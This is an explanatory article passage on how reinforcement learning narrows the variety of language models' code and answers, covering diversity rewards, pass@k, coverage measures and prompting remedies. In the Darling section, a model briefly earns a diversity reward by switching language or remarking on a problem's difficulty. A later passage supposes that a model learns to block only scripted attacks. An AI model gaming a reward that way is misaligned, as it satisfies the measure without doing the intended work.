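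Li and colleagues asked a larger model four times to name one shop in which to look for a leather wallet, a request similar to asking for a choice of library. Before training, the model answered "Amazon" every time. Afterwards, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, giving a reason each time. The new answers were more varied, but that doesn't mean they served the user better.

Multiplying has an advantage where answers are either right or wrong, because a wrong answer has a quality of 0 and gets no reward however unusual it is. But the formula can also work against a common method that is correct. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Six use method A correctly, one uses method B correctly and one fails. Each A attempt differs from two of the other seven and gets a reward of 2/7, or 0.29, while the B attempt gets 1. The average over all eight is 0.34, which is higher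 than the reward for A, so training makes method A less likely even though it solved the task every time. If A is the better method for that task, training has made the model worse at it.

On competition mathematics, Darling still outperformed training on correctness alone. Averaged over four benchmarks, the success rate on a single attempt rose by 3.5 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 1.9 for one with 14 billion. The chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. How the method measured difference mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of unusual word sequences, the model often earned the reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

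### Rewarding correct programs that differ

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) brought the same idea to code in *Beyond Pass@k*. They first measured how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the programs a model writes. When the model was rewarded only for passing tests, its programs for the same task became more alike in 57 percent of comparisons with the starting model and less alike in 36 percent.

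Their method adds a second reward, and each training step works as follows. The model writes 32 programs for one task, and a closed test environment runs each of them against the task's tests. JPlag, a program made to detect plagiarism in code, then compares all 496 pairs and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. JPlag compares the structure of programs, so changing variable names, layout or comments has little effect on the score. The diversity of the group is 1 minus the average similarity, and the reward for the group is

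number of programs that pass + λ × diversity

where λ sets the strength of the second term.

During training, each program's credit is the group's diversity with that program minus the diversity without it. For example, a group might have four programs, where three are identical and the fourth has nothing in common with them. Three of the six pairs are identical, so the diversity is 0.5. Without the fourth program it would be 0, so that program's credit is 0.5. Without one of the copies it would be 0.67, so each copy's credit is -0.17.

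Unlike Darling, this method adds the rewards for passing tests and for diversity, so a wrong program can get some reward for being unusual. In a full group of 32, one program's diversity reward is at most 2/32, or about 0.06, before multiplying by λ. The largest λ that Le Bronnec and colleagues tried was 6, which makes the maximum 0.375, well below the reward of 1 for a passing program. When they removed the reward for passing tests and kept only the diversity reward, the programs quickly became more varied and mostly stopped working.

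The next table compares training on tests alone with training on both rewards. MBPP contains short Python tasks for beginners, and the other two benchmarks contain contest problems. The success columns give the chance that a single attempt passes and the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt, tests only / both | Ten attempts, tests only / both | Diversity, tests only / both |
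|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 79.1 / 90.0 | 88.0 / 98.5 | 0.31 / 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, Code-Contest | 17.4 / 20.3 | 33.5 / 35.8 | 0.37 / 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, TACO | 29.2 / 30.3 | 48.2 / 55.5 | 0.34 / 0.70 |
| Olmo3-7B, MBPP | 64.8 / 71.6 | 84.1 / 95.0 | 0.56 / 0.87 |
| Olmo3-7B, Code-Contest | 14.5 / 14.3 | 29.0 / 30.1 | 0.47 / 0.50 |
| Olmo3-7B, TACO | 26.3 / 26.0 | 45.5 / 46.5 | 0.43 / 0.55 |

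Rewarding variety did not lower accuracy on average. Accuracy rose a lot on the beginner's tasks and moderately for Qwen on contest problems, where it barely changed for Olmo. But on 29 percent of individual tasks, a user's single request was less likely to succeed than with the starting model. That figure was 14 percent when the reward counted only tests.

For a smaller model trained only on tests, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the diversity score on MBPP from 0.30 to 0.42, well below the 0.82 that the model trained on both rewards reached at a temperature of 1. The higher temperature also made the first attempt less reliable.

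JPlag can score two programs as different even when they use the same method. Le Bronnec and colleagues grouped programs that JPlag scored as at least 70 percent similar and calculated the effective number of groups among the correct ones. On MBPP's beginner exercises, this number rose from 17 to 81 for Qwen3-8B. No such exercise has 81 different solution methods, so many of these groups must use the same method in differently structured code. On the harder TACO problems, the number rose from 1.7 to 8.3, which is more plausible as a count of real alternatives. In one of their examples, one group solved the problem with a set of reachable sums, another with a table of true and false values, and a third with a recursive search.

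Another kind of reward keeps more variety without measuring it. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that rewarding each attempt separately may be the wrong goal when a model is searching for solutions. Its method credits a correct program by how often it would be the only success in a random selection of k attempts. With 32 attempts and k set to 10, a correct program receives 0.31 if it is the only one and 0.07 if it is one of five. The method therefore stops reinforcing a common solution once it works reliably, which weakens the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe. Le Bronnec and colleagues found that the method raised diversity in 60 percent of comparisons. It also lowered Qwen3-8B's single-attempt success rate on TACO from 29.2 to 25.5 percent.

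All of these experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and short, self-contained problems. Nobody has published a similar test on agents that work in large projects. The important alternatives there are choices of library and design, and JPlag would detect little of the difference between them.

### Rewarding more than passed tests

A common method and a better, rarer one often pass the same tests. Adding a reward for speed, low memory use or security can steer training toward the better one, depending on the size of the reward. This helps rare methods only when they do better on those measures.

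Sinha and colleagues' equation shows why. In the earlier example, the model initially uses method A in 50 percent of its attempts and the equally correct method B in 20 percent. Suppose B is faster and earns a bonus on top of the reward of 1. Under the equation, B gains on A from the start only if the bonus is larger than about 0.35. With a smaller bonus, A grows faster at first because the model tries it more often. B would later recover under the equation, but in practice it may by then be too rare to appear among the attempts. For example, a method that makes up 2 percent of attempts is missing from more than half of all groups of 32 attempts.

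A reward's effect also depends on how the code is checked. Contest problems set limits on time and memory, so training on them favours efficient algorithms. Security is harder to measure. A reward based on the automatic scanners in Ong and Vikati's test would have given the top score to all 12 web applications, although none limited repeated login attempts. Scripted attacks, such as sending twenty wrong passwords in a row, would have distinguished a protected login page from an unprotected one. The model could still learn to block only the scripted attacks, so developers would have to vary them.

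Rewarding speed alone would replace one default with another, and the fastest method is often not the best one for a given project. It may use too much memory for a small device or be too complicated for a two-person team to maintain. A better design would give the model the same task under different conditions, such as a cache for a service with one process and a cache for a service with several, and run tests that match each condition. The model would then earn rewards for using a dictionary in the first case and Redis in the second.

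### Why common benchmarks miss the loss

Developers compare versions of a model mainly by benchmark scores, so a loss that the benchmark can't register is unlikely to change their decisions. The usual score for code, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw n programs, count the m that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

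where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The formula contains nothing about the programs except how many passed. If 100 of 200 programs pass, pass@10 is 99.9 percent, whether the 100 are copies of one solution or use ten different algorithms. With k set to 1, the most common choice, the score is simply the share that pass.

Coverage measures compare a model's answers with a collection of human ones. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) counts a human answer as covered if at least one model answer is close enough to it in meaning. The paper's in-boundary rate is the share of the model's answers that are close to some human answer. Suppose four people suggest uses for a rope, and two suggest lassoing cattle, one making a swing and one wearing it as a belt. If a model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash,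 it covers three of the four human answers, and two of its three answers are in bounds.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much of one group's answers a second group of the same size covered, which gives a realistic upper reference. In a task about unusual uses for objects, the second group covered 89 percent. Five open models covered 21 percent on average at a temperature of 0.3 and 50 percent at 1.0, while the in-boundary rate fell from 97 to 92 percent. The models did worst on the answers that few people gave. The size of the gap depends on how similar two answers must be to count as a match, but the models stayed below the human figure at every setting.

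A similar measure would suit code better than stories in one respect, because tests can confirm that an answer is valid. Researchers could label the approach in each correct human solution and report what share of those approaches a model produces. The two-approach test in *DivAlgo* is a small version of this. The collections of human solutions would need regular updates, because a model would otherwise get no credit for a good method that no person had submitted.

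A simpler measure could track changes between releases. Parikh scores each of the 105 models in the census by how improbable its answers are, given those of all the other models. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means the answers are half as likely. Google's score fell from 2.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, as its models' answers became more typical of the field. Anthropic's rose from 1.19 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5. Parikh suggests that running a fixed public test of this kind on every release would show whether training for diversity had reached commercial products. A similar test for code could use a list of open choices, such as which cache, random seed or database tool to use, with little effort.

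### Remedies that need no training

Programmers can't change how a company trains its model, but they can choose the input they give it. The table shows what each of the three main remedies can affect.

| Remedy | Problems it can solve | Problems it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Current documentation in the prompt | Outdated functions, and libraries newer than the model | Libraries that nobody thought to look up |
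| Written project instructions | Conventions and protections that the team has already chosen | Decisions that nobody has written down |
| Asking for alternatives | Methods the model knows but seldom offers | Methods it has not learned or writes unreliably |

Documentation has to describe the function the programmer needs, because naming the library's version did not help in *LibEvoBench*. An agent can also find the documentation on its own, but only after the library has been chosen.

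Instructions have the strongest measured effect of the three, as Zhu and colleagues' tests on real projects showed. They are also kept in a file that applies to every later request. But a team can only write down what it knows, so if nobody on the team has thought of limiting login attempts, the file won't mention it. A template of security rules shared by many teams could fill that gap, and making projects more alike in this way would be useful.

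Asking for a different solution reduced accuracy only slightly in *DivAlgo*, but Li and colleagues cite broader evaluations in which prompts for diversity often reduced quality. The larger limit is that users who don't ask get the default that training produced. A product could have the assistant compare two or three approaches before writing any code, so users wouldn't have to ask, but replies would be slower.

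None of these remedies gives a model an ability it lacks. Giagnorio and colleagues found that further training helped more for the newest languages. Prompts also leave the body of public code unchanged, unless they produce code different enough to change what later models learn.

### Does a user need variety?

A programmer who asks for a cache wants one good cache, not a sample of what other people have built. If one method is best, training a model to sometimes give a different one makes the model worse.

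Unbiased copying can give the individual user worse results than conformity. Suppose a dictionary cache is right for 90 percent of the projects that ask for a cache, and Redis is right for the other 10 percent. A model that always writes the dictionary is right 90 percent of the time. A model that picks between them at random in those same proportions, without looking at the project, is right only 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Preference matching and Spectrum Tuning, taken as goals in themselves, have this weakness wherever one answer is better than the others.

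But a model that bases its choice on the project can beat both. If it recognises the kind of project in 95 percent of cases and chooses accordingly, it is right 95 percent of the time. Its answers will vary with the project, but can be the same every time for any one project. To do this, the model must have kept the rarer method through training and be able to write a working version of it. Methods like Le Bronnec and colleagues' help with this even if no user ever wants a random answer.

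Variety between attempts does help a single user in the common case where a system writes several programs, runs the tests and returns one that passes. Ten attempts that repeat the same mistake are no more useful than one. On TACO, Le Bronnec and colleagues' reward for diversity helped Qwen3-8B most in this setting, while the model's success on a single attempt barely changed.

An assistant can also reasonably choose at random between equally good libraries, so that a fault in any one of them affects fewer users. No single user gains much from this, and each has to work with slightly more unfamiliar code, so a company has little reason to train for it unless its customers ask.

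If models should match their method to the project, benchmarks should test whether they do. A benchmark could present pairs of projects that need the same feature but differ in one relevant fact, and count a pair as solved only if the model chooses well in both. On pairs where one project runs in a single process and the other in several, a model that always writes a dictionary would score 0. A model that chose between the two methods at random would score 25 percent on average, and one that read the project files correctly would score 100 percent. Neither pass@k nor a coverage score properly separates these three models.

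Sometimes the best solution depends on something the user may know but the project's files don't show, such as a plan to move the service to several servers next month. No training method can make the model guess this reliably, but the model can learn to ask, which Claude Code seldom did in Ong and Vikati's tests. It can also learn to state what its choice assumes, as Fable 5 did in its notes about replacing the dictionary cache with Redis. A programmer who has never heard of the alternative can read such a note in seconds and learn when they will need it.
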